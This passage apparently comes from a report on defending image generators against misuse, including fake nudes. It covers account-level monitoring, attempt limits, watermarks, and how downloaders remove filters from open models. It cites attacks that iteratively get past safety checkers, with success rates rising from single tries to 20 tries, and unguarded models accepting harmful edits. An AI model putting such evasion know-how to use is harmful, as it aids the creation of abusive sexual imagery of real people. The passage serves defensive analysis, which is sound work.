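All the designs so far check one request at a time. An operator can also check each account's history, which can reveal an attack that no single request would. For example, 20 slightly different versions of the same photograph, 19 of them blocked, are much more suspicious together than any one alone.

The tests by Shi and colleagues show why a limit on attempts might work. On a single try, their attack got past Stable Diffusion's checker for 7.5% of the target pictures, past NudeNet for 1.5% and past the whole-picture classifier for 0.5%. With up to 20 tries and the checker's responses as feedback, these rates rose to 80.0%, 43.5% and 18.5%. The successful cases needed eight or nine tries on average, so suspending an account after three blocks would probably have stopped many of them.

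These figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Kandinsky, the attack usually succeeded on the first try, so limiting attempts would have done almost nothing. The experiments also had no account system, so the results don't show how many attackers would get around a limit by opening another account.

Account-level review can also find misuse that the filters miss. OpenAI describes a system in which automated tools and human reviewers look for patterns across a user's activity to detect attempts to get dangerous biological information. The system uses the image safety model's judgements as one of its signals, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds continuing misuse. OpenAI does not report how many violations this review finds, how long it takes, how many suspensions are mistaken, or how many people return under another account.

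Monitoring can continue after a picture leaves the service. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and standard metadata recording the picture's origin. Both help it tell whether its products made a picture found elsewhere. Investigators could use these marks to trace a picture that got past every filter and help the operator fix the weakness that let it through. But the Images 2.0 card doesn't report how often either mark survives cropping, compression or deliberate removal, or how often tracing a picture has led to a repair.

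An operator could test these measures by applying a new limit or review process to a random half of suspicious accounts and comparing how many violating pictures each half obtained. For the most serious content, withholding the protection from half the accounts would be unacceptable. The operator could instead introduce the measure in stages or compare the periods before and after it began, though neither would be as convincing.

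Review after the fact comes too late to protect the person in the first image, but someone who makes a fake nude of one classmate may well try others, so blocking the account early still prevents harm. Review also requires keeping a history of people's requests, which reduces their privacy. Operators can limit this by keeping the history for a limited time and showing reviewers only the accounts that automated checks flag. Without published results, it is unknown how much harm this prevents in practice.

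### When users can remove the checks

Most of these layers protect only a system that the operator controls. Someone who downloads an open generator can run it without a prompt filter, an image safety checker or an account limit. InGuard is easy for an operator to add because it doesn't change the generator's weights, but a downloader can easily leave it out for the same reason.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the online version of Alibaba's Qwen image editor blocked 61.9% of requests to edit unsafe sexual pictures, while the copy that the researchers ran themselves blocked none. Similarly, three open models that Ye and colleagues ran without safeguards accepted all 766 of their harmful edits.

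Unguarded models sometimes fail to carry out the harmful requests they accept, which offers some protection for now. The three unguarded models produced highly harmful edits for 54% to 75% of the requests. GPT Image 2, with its safeguards on, did so for 62%, more than two of the three unguarded models. It refused nearly a third of the requests but carried out most of the others.

Concept erasure that changes the weights is harder to remove, because a downloader can't turn it off by deleting a few lines of code. Someone with enough skill and suitable pictures can try to train the content back in and share the result with people who lack that skill. Erasure therefore delays misuse of a downloadable model and makes it harder, but doesn't reliably prevent it. Developers could keep the most capable generators behind a hosted service, but this would lose the research and private use that open weights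 allow.

Many people who misuse open models use a website that runs the model instead of downloading it, such as the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics audited. The site's owner can add the checks back, and the hosting platform can require them. Visitors can't then remove the checks, but the audit found that very few of these sites had any.
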